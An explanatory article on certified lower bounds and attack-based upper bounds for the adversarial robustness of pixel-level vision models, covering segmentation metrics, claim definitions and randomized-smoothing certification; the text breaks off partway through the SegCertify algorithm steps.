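# Certified and measured robustness of pixel-level vision models

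## What dense prediction is and how its robustness is bounded from two sides

Dense prediction covers the computer vision tasks that need one output for every pixel of an image, whereas an image classifier gives a single output for the whole image. In semantic segmentation the output is a class, such as road, pedestrian or sky. In monocular depth estimation it is the distance from the camera to whatever the pixel shows. Engineers use segmentation when they need to know where things are as well as what they are, e.g. in street scenes for automated driving or in endoscopy images that may show a polyp. The running example in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) is a network that divides photographs of Mars into bedrock, sand, soil and rocks of two sizes.

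A change to an image that a person would not notice can completely alter a vision network's output. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation, and in dense prediction a single one can alter many thousands of labels. The robustness of a segmentation model is the degree to which its labels survive the worst perturbation of a given size. Nobody can measure this directly for a network of practical size, so researchers report two bounds, which can be far apart: a level below which performance provably cannot fall, and a level to which an actual attack has reduced it.

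### From class scores to a label map

A colour image of height H and width W is an array of H × W × 3 numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A segmentation network turns this array into another one with K numbers per pixel, one score for each of the K classes. These raw scores are the logits. The label of a pixel is the class with the largest logit, and all the labels together form the predicted label map. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, write this as

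$$\hat{Y}_\omega = \arg\max_k f^k(X)_\omega,$$

where $X$ is the image, $\omega$ a pixel and $f^k(X)_\omega$ the logit of class $k$ at that pixel. Many networks add a softmax step, which converts the logits of each pixel into probabilities that sum to one. The order of the classes stays the same, and so does the label.

Suppose the logits at one pixel are 4.1 for road, 3.8 for pavement and −2.0 for sky. The predicted label is road, with a margin of 0.3 over pavement. A perturbation that lowers the road score by a little more than 0.15 and raises the pavement score by the same amount flips the label. If the margin were 6, the same perturbation would not change the label. An image of 1024 by 1024 pixels, a size that Massena and colleagues use, requires just over a million such decisions, and the network computes all of them from the same input.

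### How large a perturbation is

An attacker adds an array δ to the image X, so the network receives X + δ. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of δ that the attacker may use, as measured by a norm. The two most common norms in this literature are l2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and l-infinity, the largest absolute change to any single value.

Changing a one-pixel image from (0.50, 0.20, 0.70) to (0.53, 0.16, 0.70) is a perturbation of (0.03, −0.04, 0). Its l2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, and its l-infinity norm is 0.04. An attacker with a budget of 0.045 may make this change if the budget limits the l-infinity norm, but not if it limits the l2 norm. An l-infinity budget of 0.04 also permits the perturbation (0.04, 0.04, 0.04), which has an l2 norm of about 0.069.

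The difference is modest with three values but enormous with three million. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) follows general practice and allows an l-infinity budget of 8/255, so every value may move by about 3% of its range. On a 1024 by 1024 colour image, changing every value by the full amount gives a perturbation with an l2 norm of about 56. Massena and colleagues compute certificates for images of that size at l2 budgets of 0.1 and 0.17. A claim of robustness "at ε = 0.1" therefore means very little unless its author gives the norm and the scale of the pixel values.

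### Scoring a label map

Consider a map of twelve pixels with two classes, road (R) and pedestrian (P). The model gets one pedestrian pixel wrong.

| True labels | Predicted labels |
|---|---|
| R R R R | R R R R |
| R R P R | R R P R |
| R R P R | R R R R |

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the correct class, here 11/12 or 91.7%. Intersection over union (IoU) works class by class. For class c it is

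$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FP_c + FN_c},$$

where $TP_c$ counts the pixels that the model correctly labels c, $FP_c$ those that it wrongly labels c, and $FN_c$ those of class c that it labels as something else. Road has ten correct pixels and one false one, hence 10/11 or 90.9%. Pedestrian has one correct and one missed, hence 50%. The mean over the classes, mIoU, is 70.5%. If an attacker now removes the remaining pedestrian pixel, pixel accuracy falls to 83.3%, which still looks respectable, while mIoU falls to 41.7% because the pedestrian has vanished from the map.

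mIoU has more than one definition. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), the paper behind the most common street-scene benchmark, the counts run over the whole test set before anyone divides, and pixels marked void do not count at all. The Mars study computes mIoU for each image. Halmosi and colleagues report both a pooled and an image-by-image average, and the two can differ a good deal on the same predictions.

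Even scores on unperturbed images ("clean" scores) are well short of 100%. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a general-purpose vision model, reports an mIoU of 81.1 on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. On ADE20k, which has more varied scenes, the best result of any method at the time was 63.0. An mIoU of 40 under attack is therefore a larger drop from the clean score on Cityscapes than on ADE20k.

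### The worst case, and why nobody can compute it

Massena and colleagues define worst-case performance as the minimum of a score over all perturbed images within the budget:

$$h_\epsilon(X,Y) = \min_{\tilde{X} \in \mathcal{B}^\epsilon_p(X)} h\big(f(\tilde{X}), Y\big).$$

Here $Y$ is the true label map, $h$ is a score such as pixel accuracy, and $\mathcal{B}^\epsilon_p(X)$ is the set of all images that differ from $X$ by at most ε in the chosen norm. The minimum can never exceed the clean score, because the attacker can leave the image unchanged. It also never rises as ε grows, because a larger budget keeps all the old options and adds new ones. The attacker must use a single perturbation for the entire image, so if one pixel's prediction flips only when the image brightens and another's only when it darkens, the attacker cannot flip both.

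The minimum is hard to compute. Many vision networks consist of linear steps and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. If we knew which ReLUs were passing their input on and which were outputting zero, the whole network would be linear and a standard solver could find the minimum. With n ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ such combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, which means that every known exact method can take exponential time on the hardest cases. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that hard cases remain even when the weights are slightly noisy, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. This result concerns worst-case networks and leaves open how hard it is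 to verify a typical trained one.

Exact verification is often tractable for small networks. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, found that most ReLUs cannot switch on or off within a small perturbation budget. In a handwritten-digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, only about 121 per image could switch, and their solver took 3.5 seconds per image on average. Training matters as much as size. A network with the same design but different training had 546 ReLUs that could switch and took 136 seconds per image. For a third network with only 500 ReLUs, the solver failed to resolve about 16% of the test images within the limit of 20 minutes each.

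Verifiers have improved a great deal since then, but the limit remains. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of six small image classifiers trained to make proofs possible. A leading verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks, and 2,994 of them ran out of time. On the worst of the six networks, 14.3% did. Memory is another obstacle. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) notes that the common tools must hold a network's weights, and the much larger tables of bounds derived from them, on one graphics processor.

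All of these checks determine whether an image's single label can change. Segmentation requires finding how many of a million labels can change together, so a solver would also have to work out which groups of pixels the same perturbation can mislabel. The benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe include image classifiers and a cut-down object detector, but no semantic segmentation network. Massena and colleagues call the exact computation infeasible in practice, and the competition results don't contradict them.

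### A bound from below and a bound from above

A certificate is a proof that the score stays at or above some level C for every perturbation within the budget. "Every" includes the worst one, so C cannot exceed the true minimum. (Certificates that rest on random sampling, the main kind for large segmentation models, hold with a stated probability such as 99.9%.) An attack is a search for a damaging perturbation, usually one that follows the gradient of some measure of error. Whatever it finds is one member of the set over which the minimum runs, so the resulting score A cannot lie below the minimum. Together:

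$$C \le h_\epsilon(X,Y) \le A.$$

The same ordering holds for averages over a test set, as long as both numbers refer to the same model, images, score, norm and budget. If A is below C under those conditions, there is a mistake somewhere or, with a sampled certificate, the certificate has failed, which it is allowed to do with a small probability. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, uses the ordering to check its own proofs and reports that accuracy under attack was above certified accuracy at every budget. This check is useful for finding errors, but a weak attack would pass it too, because it leaves A high.

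Suppose a segmentation model has a clean pixel accuracy of 92% and, at the same perturbation budget, a certified accuracy of 60% and an accuracy under attack of 85%. Its true worst-case accuracy at that budget is between 60% and 85%.

The certified 60% means that no perturbation within the budget, including any found by future attacks, can bring pixel accuracy on these images below 60%. It does not show that an attack can bring accuracy close to 60%, since the proof method may be loose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a loose certificate can fail on a model that is in fact robust. The 60% guarantee does not apply to larger budgets, other norms or new images.

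The 85% shows that some perturbation lowers the model's accuracy by seven points. The search may have missed a worse one, so the figure does not show that the model keeps 85% accuracy under attack, although such numbers are often read that way. This is a particular concern for segmentation, because the attack must flip the predictions for thousands of pixels at once. In *TsallisPGD*, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual error measure directs much of the attack at pixels that are already misclassified, which makes models look more robust than they are. When Halmosi and colleagues ran ten attacks against segmentation models with published claims of robustness, several scores dropped to almost zero.

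There is also no reason to take the midpoint, 72.5%, as an estimate. Tjeng and colleagues give all three numbers, which is rare, for four classifiers of digits that share one design but were each trained for a different l-infinity budget. The table restates their error rates as accuracies. The certified column comes from earlier work by other researchers, and the attack is strong and gradient-based.

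| Budget (l-infinity) | Certified accuracy | Exact worst case | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% |
| 0.2 | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% |
| 0.3 | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% |
| 0.4 | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% |

In each row, the exact value is closer to the attack's estimate than to the certified bound. But the gap between the attack's estimate and the exact value grows from 0.3 points to almost ten as the budget rises, and in the last row the exact value is not far from midway between the estimate and the bound. These are tiny classifiers with certificates from the 2010s, so the proportions probably do not carry over to segmentation. On a segmentation network, Massena and colleagues also found that the gap between certified and attacked pixel accuracy grew with the budget, but they had no exact value to show which was further off.

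A tighter proof raises the lower bound on a model's robustness and a stronger attack reduces the upper bound, but changing the model itself requires training. In adversarial training, the most successful approach in practice, each step perturbs the training images with an attack on the current weights, then updates the weights to reduce the error on those images. This often makes a model harder to attack but doesn't prove that it is robust, so a certified score has to be computed separately.

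These bounds show that one model is more robust than another only when its certified accuracy is higher than the other's attacked accuracy. Suppose one model has a certified accuracy of 60% and an attacked accuracy of 85%, and a rival has 50% and 80%. The rival may still be more robust, because the two intervals overlap. If an attack had reduced the rival's accuracy to 55%, the first model would be more robust, because its worst-case accuracy is at least 60%.

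## Deciding exactly what is claimed about the pixels

"This model is robust at ε = 0.1" can mean many different things, even when the norm and the scale of the pixel values are given. A complete claim would be that, on these 500 street scenes, no perturbation with an l2 norm of up to 0.1 can bring the share of correctly labelled pixels below 80%, where the share covers every pixel except void ones and an abstention counts as an error. Each part of that claim is a choice, and the same model can pass under one choice and fail under another. A certificate and an attack bound the same quantity only if both follow the same choices.

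### One pixel, all pixels or a number of pixels

The strictest claim is that the whole label map stays the same. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers two direct ways to prove it, both using randomized smoothing, which labels an image by majority vote over many noisy copies. The first treats each possible label map as one class and votes between maps, so a single pixel whose label changes from copy to copy splits the vote. The second certifies every pixel separately and takes the smallest certified radius as the radius of the map. If two million pixels have a radius of 0.5 and one has a radius of 0.01, the map's radius is 0.01. In a simulation with 100 pixels, one of them five times as error-prone as the others, both methods failed as the noise grew. A third method, which could leave out the error-prone pixel, kept certifying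 nearly all the others if it drew enough noisy copies.

Most published claims are therefore about individual pixels, each of which is guaranteed to keep its label under every perturbation within the budget. If 80% of the pixels have this guarantee, then at least 80% keep their labels under whichever perturbation the attacker chooses, though the converse need not hold.

Any one perturbation may leave many labels unchanged even when few pixels can be certified individually. If 50 of 100 pixels flip only when the image brightens and the other 50 only when it darkens, the share of individually certifiable pixels is 0%, yet any one perturbation leaves at least 50 labels unchanged. A collective certificate directly bounds the number of labels that stay unchanged under any one perturbation, which can be far higher than the number of individually certifiable pixels for the same model.

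The claim can also be about a region. For a connected patch of pixels that a network labels as polyp, Massena and colleagues compute a perturbation size that an attacker must exceed to change the labels of 90% of the patch. For assisting a surgeon, this is probably more useful than a guarantee for each pixel, because a polyp with a slightly ragged edge is still visible.

### The same label or the right label

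Fischer and colleagues prove stability, meaning that a certified pixel keeps the label predicted for the input image, whether or not that label is correct. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) instead starts from a definition based on correctness, in which an attack succeeds when the output differs from the true label.

Suppose a network labels a pedestrian as road by a wide margin. The stability claim holds for those pixels, perhaps up to a large attack budget, but the correctness claim fails even with no attack. In the extreme case, a network that labels every pixel of every image as road is perfectly stable and useless. Massena and colleagues compute both properties from the same margins between class scores, except that the correctness version assigns a radius of zero to every pixel the network already gets wrong.

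A correctness result follows from a stability result and the clean accuracy. If 92% of the pixels are correct on the clean image and no perturbation within the budget changes more than 5% of the labels, at least 87% of the pixels stay correct. The derivation doesn't work in reverse, because an attack that makes five correct pixels out of 100 wrong and five wrong ones correct changes ten labels without changing the accuracy.

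Stability can be computed without true labels, so an engineer can measure it on every image a camera delivers, whereas measuring correctness requires an annotated test set. But a high stability score is not very informative without the clean accuracy, because training can trade one for the other. When Massena and colleagues trained a network for accuracy alone, it labelled 92.07% of Cityscapes pixels correctly, but its decisions were too brittle for meaningful certificates at any budget of interest. To get their certified results, they trained the network differently and gave up some accuracy.

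### Abstentions and coarser labels

The third method of Fischer and colleagues leaves pixels out by abstaining. The smoothed model labels a pixel only if one class wins more than a share τ of the votes, and otherwise returns no label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, every labelled pixel receives the same certified radius,

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With τ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.17. On full-size Cityscapes images this setting gave an accuracy of 88% with abstentions on 11% of the pixels. A claim that permits abstentions describes this as a certified segmentation of a street. A claim that demands a label for every pixel fails on almost every image.

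*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2024) reports that randomized smoothing abstained on 19.3% of pixels at object boundaries in Cityscapes, against 5.1% elsewhere. A distant pedestrian or a thin pole consists mostly of boundary, so an overall abstention rate of a few percent may hide a failure to certify these objects.

There is also a trap in the guarantee itself. Fischer and colleagues state that a labelled pixel keeps its label for every perturbation up to R, which would mean that the model doesn't abstain there under attack. Their proof covers only the winning class. Suppose a class wins 76% of the votes at a pixel, just above the threshold of 75%. A perturbation of size R can reduce that share to

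$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.76) - \Phi^{-1}(0.75)\big) \approx 0.51.$$

The class still has a majority, so no other class can replace it, but its 51% share is below the threshold, so the model abstains. An attack can also turn an abstention into a wrong label. If a wrong class has 70% of the votes at a pixel, the model abstains on the clean image, but an attack may push that share above 75%. Two images within R of each other never receive different labels at the same pixel, although the model may abstain on one of them. Anyone who relies on the stronger reading should therefore say whether a new abstention counts as a change.

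Anani and colleagues use coarser labels for pixels where the exact class is uncertain. If the votes at a pixel are split between car and truck, their method tries to certify the label "vehicle". It picks the level of detail for each pixel from a first batch of noisy copies and runs the statistical test on a second batch, because using the same copies for both would invalidate the test. On COCO-Stuff, a dataset with 171 classes, abstentions fell from 21.7% to 14.2%. A coarser label is a weaker claim, so their metric gives it a lower score, which prevents a model from scoring well by certifying very coarse labels everywhere. A correct certified label that covers G of K classes earns 1 − log G / log K points. A label that covers six of 19 classes earns about 0.39, and an exact class earns 1. The coarser label may be enough for a car that must brake for trucks and buses alike, but not for a system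 that counts trucks.

### Which pixels count

Many datasets have a background class for everything the annotators did not name. In the validation set of PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, Halmosi and colleagues count 74% of the pixels as background. One of the models they attacked at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 kept a pixel accuracy of 46.15% with the background included, but only 9.06% without it. The higher figure suggests a damaged but partly working model, even though nearly every object seems to have disappeared from its predictions.

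A model that labels every pixel as background would do better than either, with a pixel accuracy of about 74% at any budget, because its output never changes. That is slightly above the 71.7% that the best model in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) kept under attack on the same dataset at 8/255. But the constant model has a much lower mIoU. With 21 classes, its IoU is 0.74 on background and zero on the others, a mean of about 3.5%, whereas the trained model kept 34.6%.

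Fischer and colleagues leave the background out on Pascal Context, scoring only the 59 foreground classes. Croce and colleagues argue for including it, because no real attacker would restrict a perturbation to the foreground, so a model has to be robust at every pixel whatever its true label. Their argument is strongest when an attack makes the model predict objects that aren't there. If the model predicts a bird in an empty sky, every affected pixel has the true label "background", so foreground-only accuracy doesn't count the error. Croce and colleagues also found that, on ADE20k, a network trained with the background class reached the same clean mIoU on the other 150 classes as one trained without it, 43.8%.

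Both scores are informative, but they can differ by a factor of five, so a claim should include both or at least specify which score it uses.

### Depth and other numeric outputs

A robustness claim about a class label can require that the label stay the same, but a claim about a depth estimate needs a tolerance because almost any perturbation changes the estimate a little.

Suppose a certificate guarantees that the depth estimate at one pixel stays between 18.3 and 21.6 metres, and the true distance is 20 metres. The estimate is always within 10% of the truth, but it may be off by more than one metre. At a nearer pixel, with a true distance of 2 metres and a certified interval from 1.6 to 2.4, the estimate is always within one metre but may be off by 20%. A tolerance in metres therefore allows large relative errors for nearby obstacles, while a relative tolerance allows large errors in metres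 for distant ones.

*Bound Tightening Network for Robust Crowd Counting* (2024) certifies a numeric output of this kind. The network produces a density map, whose values add up to the number of people in the photograph. For every perturbation within an l-infinity budget, the method proves that the value $z_i$ at each output pixel i lies between a lower bound $\underline{z}_i$ and an upper bound $\overline{z}_i$. With $GT_i$ as the true value, training then reduces the sum

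$$\sum_i \max\big(|GT_i - \underline{z}_i|,\ |\overline{z}_i - GT_i|\big),$$

which is the largest total error that the intervals permit. The interval on its own is a stability claim, and the distance to the true value turns it into a correctness claim. The unit matters here too. If each of 10,000 output pixels can move by only 0.01, every pixel looks safe, but the intervals allow the headcount to move by 100. One perturbation probably can't push all of them to their limits at once, so the real worst case may be much smaller.

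Anani and colleagues list two extensions of randomized smoothing to outputs other than classes. Median smoothing certifies the median of a numeric output over the noisy copies, and center smoothing applies to any output for which there is a measure of distance. Much robustness testing of depth models takes a different form. Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, generate artificial 3D scenes and alter the objects, camera, materials or lighting in a controlled way. Their benchmark measures how depth models respond to such changes, whereas an l-infinity certificate gives a guarantee about small perturbations of the pixel values.

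### A fixed budget or a fixed amount of damage

Massena and colleagues sort robustness claims by two questions. Given a budget, what is the worst score that the model could reach? And given an amount of damage, what budget does an attacker need to cause it? The first question asks for the worst-case performance $h_\epsilon(X,Y)$ from the previous section. For the second they define the generalized robustness radius of an image X with true labels Y:

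$$R_\kappa(X,Y) = \inf\{\epsilon \ge 0 \mid \exists \tilde{X} \in \mathcal{B}^\epsilon_p(X):\ \kappa[h(f(\tilde{X}),Y)] = 1\}.$$

Here κ is a test that returns 1 when the score meets a damage criterion, such as pixel accuracy at or below 50%. The criterion can also be relative, such as a loss of half the clean accuracy. $R_\kappa$ is the smallest budget at which some perturbation makes κ return 1. Certificates also bound this radius from below, and attacks bound it from above. If an attack halves the clean accuracy with a perturbation of size 0.3, the radius for that criterion is at most 0.3.

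For a single image, one curve answers both questions: the worst score as a function of the budget. But the two questions can rank models differently. Suppose model A has a worst-case accuracy of 80% at a budget of 0.1 and drops below 50% at 0.2, while model B has 75% at 0.1 and stays above 50% until 0.4. Model A is better on the first question at a budget of 0.1, but model B is better on the second for a loss of half the pixels.

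Massena and colleagues answer both questions for a network that finds polyps in endoscopy images. Their score is the false negative rate, the share of true polyp pixels that the network misses. They certify that this rate stays at or below 76.8% at an l2 budget of 0.2, and that raising it to 70% takes a budget of at least 0.423, averaged over images. Because the second figure is a mean, it does not conflict with the first, which seems to allow a rate of 70% at less than half that budget. A few images that are very hard to attack can raise the mean while many others reach 70% at much smaller budgets. An answer to the second question should therefore include the distribution of budgets over images, or at least the smallest one.

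The score h matters as much as the question. At a budget of 0.1 on Cityscapes, Massena and colleagues certify a pixel accuracy of 81.80% but an IoU of 3.83% for the class "person", down from 47.37% without an attack. They do not state whether the same trained network produced both certified figures. People occupy few pixels, so even if an attack can flip only a modest share of an image, the proof cannot rule out that this share includes nearly all the pixels showing people.

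Attacks follow the same division, and confusing the two questions can make a model look safer than it is. An attack called ALMAProx looks for the smallest perturbation that mislabels 99% of the pixels. Halmosi and colleagues clipped its perturbations to 8/255 to use it at a fixed budget. Against one Cityscapes model trained entirely on attacked images, the clipped attack reduced pixel accuracy only from 84.7% to 82.4%, while their full set of ten attacks reduced it to 48.4%. ALMAProx was not designed for a fixed budget, and clipping probably removed much of its effect.

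### Averaging mIoU over classes or over images

The pooled mIoU and the image-by-image mIoU can judge the same attack very differently. Halmosi and colleagues call them class-wise mIoU (CmIoU) and image-wise mIoU (NmIoU) and define them, for C classes and N images, as

$$\mathrm{CmIoU} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\sum_{n} TP_{cn}}{\sum_{n}(TP_{cn}+FP_{cn}+FN_{cn})},$$

$$\mathrm{NmIoU} = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{TP_{cn}}{TP_{cn}+FP_{cn}+FN_{cn}}.$$

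Suppose there are two images of 10,000 pixels each. Image 1 has 9,900 background pixels and a bird of 100 pixels. Image 2 has 6,000 background pixels and a bird of 4,000 pixels. Under attack, the model labels every pixel in image 1 as background but still labels image 2 correctly.

For CmIoU, the background has 15,900 correct pixels and 100 pixels wrongly labelled as background, so its IoU is 15,900/16,000 = 0.994. The bird class has 4,000 correct pixels and 100 missed ones, so its IoU is 4,000/4,100 = 0.976. The mean is about 0.98. For NmIoU, image 1 has an IoU of 0.99 for the background and 0 for the bird, a mean of 0.495. Image 2 scores 1, so the average over the two images is about 0.75. The table compares this attack with two others on the same images.

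| Attack | Pixel accuracy | CmIoU | NmIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the small bird in image 1 | 99.5% | 0.985 | 0.748 |
| Turn 100 pixels of the large bird in image 2 into background | 99.5% | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| Turn 200 background pixels in image 1 into bird | 99.0% | 0.970 | 0.828 |

Halmosi and colleagues added NmIoU after seeing attacks delete small objects. Unlike accuracy and CmIoU, it distinguishes losing a whole small bird from losing a small piece at the edge of a large one.

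NmIoU is undefined when a class appears in neither the true labels nor the prediction for an image, because its IoU there is 0/0. Suppose the example had a third class, dog, that is absent from both images. After the first attack, the NmIoU is 0.50 if absent classes count as 0, 0.75 if the scorer skips them and 0.83 if they count as 1. Most photographs contain only a few of the possible classes, so a report of NmIoU needs to state which rule it uses.

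The table also shows why a test-set mIoU is not a sum over images: the damage that one image does to the score depends on the counts from all the others. On image 1 alone, erasing the bird is the worst thing an attacker can do, giving an image mIoU of 0.495 against 0.657 for the 200 false bird pixels. But the false pixels give the lower CmIoU, 0.970 against 0.985 for erasing the bird, because they enlarge the denominator of a class that image 2 dominates.

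This has consequences for attacks. To get the worst accuracy from several attacks, one picks the most damaging attack for each image. Halmosi and colleagues also do this for mIoU, using the mIoU of each image, which can miss the lowest CmIoU, as it would in the example. Croce and colleagues treat the choice as a combinatorial problem over the whole test set, too large to solve exactly. They start with the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU, go through the images in random order, and switch an image to another attack whenever the total falls. After five to ten rounds there is usually nothing left to improve. They also derive a quantity that does split by image,

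$$\mathrm{mIoU} \le \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{TP_c}{N_c},$$

where $N_c$ is the number of pixels whose true class is c. The attacker can't alter $N_c$, so each correct pixel has a fixed weight of $1/N_c$ and every image contributes separately. This gives an attack a target to push down, but a certificate needs a bound from the other side.

Finding the exact worst-case mean IoU (mIoU) requires considering all classes and images together, because per-pixel guarantees cannot simply be added up. For example, if three classes have 100 pixels each, and 90 pixels of each class have a certified, correct label, certified pixel accuracy is 270/300, or 90%. The IoU of one class is lowest when its ten uncertified pixels are wrong and all 20 uncertified pixels of the other classes are labeled as that class, which gives 90/120 = 0.75. The same holds for each class, so 0.75 is a valid lower bound on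 mIoU. But this bound counts every uncertified pixel as a false label for both wrong classes, and a pixel can have only one label. The 30 pixels can add at most 30 false labels, and the worst arrangement spreads them evenly across the classes, for an mIoU of 90/110 = 0.82. The double counting gets worse with more classes.

### Which image the certificate is about

The researcher knows that the images in a labelled test set are clean. A deployed model may receive an image that someone has already altered, and the certificate applies to the image it receives.

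In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) criticize current certification practice because researchers usually present a certified radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Without knowledge of the true class, it is only a bound on the distance to the nearest input that gets a different label. If an attacker has already moved an image deep into the wrong class, the model can certify the wrong label, and the nearest different label may be the correct one. Clean and attacked inputs can both be certified, so a certificate can't distinguish between them, a problem Cullen and colleagues call "detection without distinction". Their extreme example is a classifier that gives every input the same class with a probability of 0.75. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, it earns an uninformative radius of about 0.67σ on every input.

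In a street scene, an attack could make a model label a pedestrian's pixels as road, with predictions stable enough for every one of those labels to be certified. The stability claim would be true, but the car's vision system would miss the pedestrian.

A certificate computed at run time is still informative if there is a limit on how far the attacker can move the image. Cullen and colleagues concede the main premise of this argument, that the label cannot change if the attacker stays within the certified radius. Suppose attackers can move an image by at most 0.1 and the received image has a certified radius of 0.17 at some pixel. Because distance is symmetric, the original image lies inside that radius, so the model prefers the same class at that pixel on both images. An attack may have taken place, but it did not change this label. The label may still be wrong, as it would have been on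 the original. The dispute is therefore about whether anyone can justify the limit, which nobody can do for an attacker who can alter the pixel values freely.

A second reply is that the force of the objection depends on how certificates are used. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) describes two uses. An application can act only on predictions with a large enough certified radius and pass the rest to a person, or it can label everything and rely on a lower bound on accuracy under attack. The objection applies most strongly to the first use, which relies on individual certificates for images of unknown origin. The lower bound is computed on a test set with known labels and counts only correct predictions, so the constant classifier would score badly on it.

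Cullen and colleagues also accept that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other safeguards. They offer no measurements to support this prediction. More concretely, they warn that certificates help attackers, because a published radius lets them identify perturbations too small to be worth trying. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

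## Certifying pixels with random noise

Most certificates for full-size segmentation networks come from randomized smoothing. The method needs no access to a network's weights or structure, because the guarantee depends only on how often the network's outputs agree across noisy copies of the input.

### One label for one image

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, builds a new classifier g from any existing classifier f, the base model. For an image x, g returns the class that f returns most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ changes every value of x:

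$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose the base model returns "bus" for a share p of the noisy copies, and an attacker shifts the image by δ. The cloud of noisy copies shifts too, but for a small δ the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so the share of "bus" votes cannot fall far. The worst possible base model separates "bus" from everything else by a flat boundary at right angles to δ. If that boundary is at distance d from x, a noisy copy stays on the "bus" side with probability Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A vote share of p therefore puts the boundary at distance σΦ⁻¹(p). The attacker must move the image that far before "bus" loses its majority, so the certified radius is

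$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With σ = 0.25, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.32 and a share of 99% gives 0.58. For a flat boundary the formula is exact, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone. Knowing the runner-up's share helps. The full theorem gives

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $p_A$ is the winner's share and $p_B$ the runner-up's. If "bus" has 60% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%, the radius is 0.19, against 0.06 from the simpler formula. Most implementations use the simpler formula anyway, because it requires an estimate of only one share.

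That share has to be estimated by sampling. A statistical test turns the vote count into a lower bound on p that holds with confidence 1 − α, and this bound goes into the formula. If all n copies agree, the bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$. With α = 0.001, 100 unanimous copies give a bound of 0.933 and a radius of 1.5σ. With 100,000, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ, so a thousand times as much computation makes the radius about 2.5 times as large. Researchers who certify image classifiers typically use between 10,000 and 100,000 copies. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time in the original experiments at about 110 seconds per image.

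The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. A Cityscapes image has 1024 × 2048 pixels, or about 6.3 million values. Noise with σ = 0.25 on every value has an l2 norm of about 630, whereas the radius it certifies in the main segmentation experiments is 0.17. The base model therefore has to work on very noisy images, and ordinary networks do not. In *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models*, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues smoothed a segmentation network trained only on clean images, and its certified pixel accuracy on Cityscapes was 18%. A network of the same design trained with noise reached 88%, but training with noise lowered pixel accuracy on clean images from 97% to 91% and mIoU from 0.81 to 0.57.

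### Why the direct extensions fail

A vote between whole label maps succeeds only if one map gets more than half of the votes. If the base model gets each pixel wrong in only one noisy copy per million, independently of the other pixels, the chance that all 2,097,152 pixels of a Cityscapes image are right in the same copy is about 12%. No map then has a majority. Real errors are not independent, so this example is too pessimistic, but moving one object edge by one pixel is enough to change the map.

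The smallest certified radius among the pixels can be close to zero, because a pixel at one of these edges may split its votes 55 to 45 between road and pavement.

If each pixel's certificate may be false with probability α = 0.001, up to 2,097 certificates per image can be false on average, and the confidence that all of them hold drops to zero. Dividing α by the number of pixels restores the confidence, because the chance that at least one of N tests fails is at most the sum of their individual chances, even if the pixels are not independent. But a stricter test needs more votes, so some pixels that would have passed now fail. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) gives this effect as the reason sampling-based verification has mostly been limited to classifiers.

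### SegCertify step by step

SegCertify, the algorithm of Fischer and colleagues, avoids the edge problem by abstaining. It reduces the statistical problem by testing only whether a pixel's vote share exceeds the threshold τ, without estimating the share. For an image with N pixels, it works as follows.

1. Run the base model on a few noisy copies, ten in the main experiments, and note the most frequent class at each pixel. This class is the guess for that pixel.
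2. Run the base model on n new noisy copies and count the votes for each pixel's guess.
3. For each pixel, compute a p-value: the probability of getting at least this many votes by luck if the true share were only τ.
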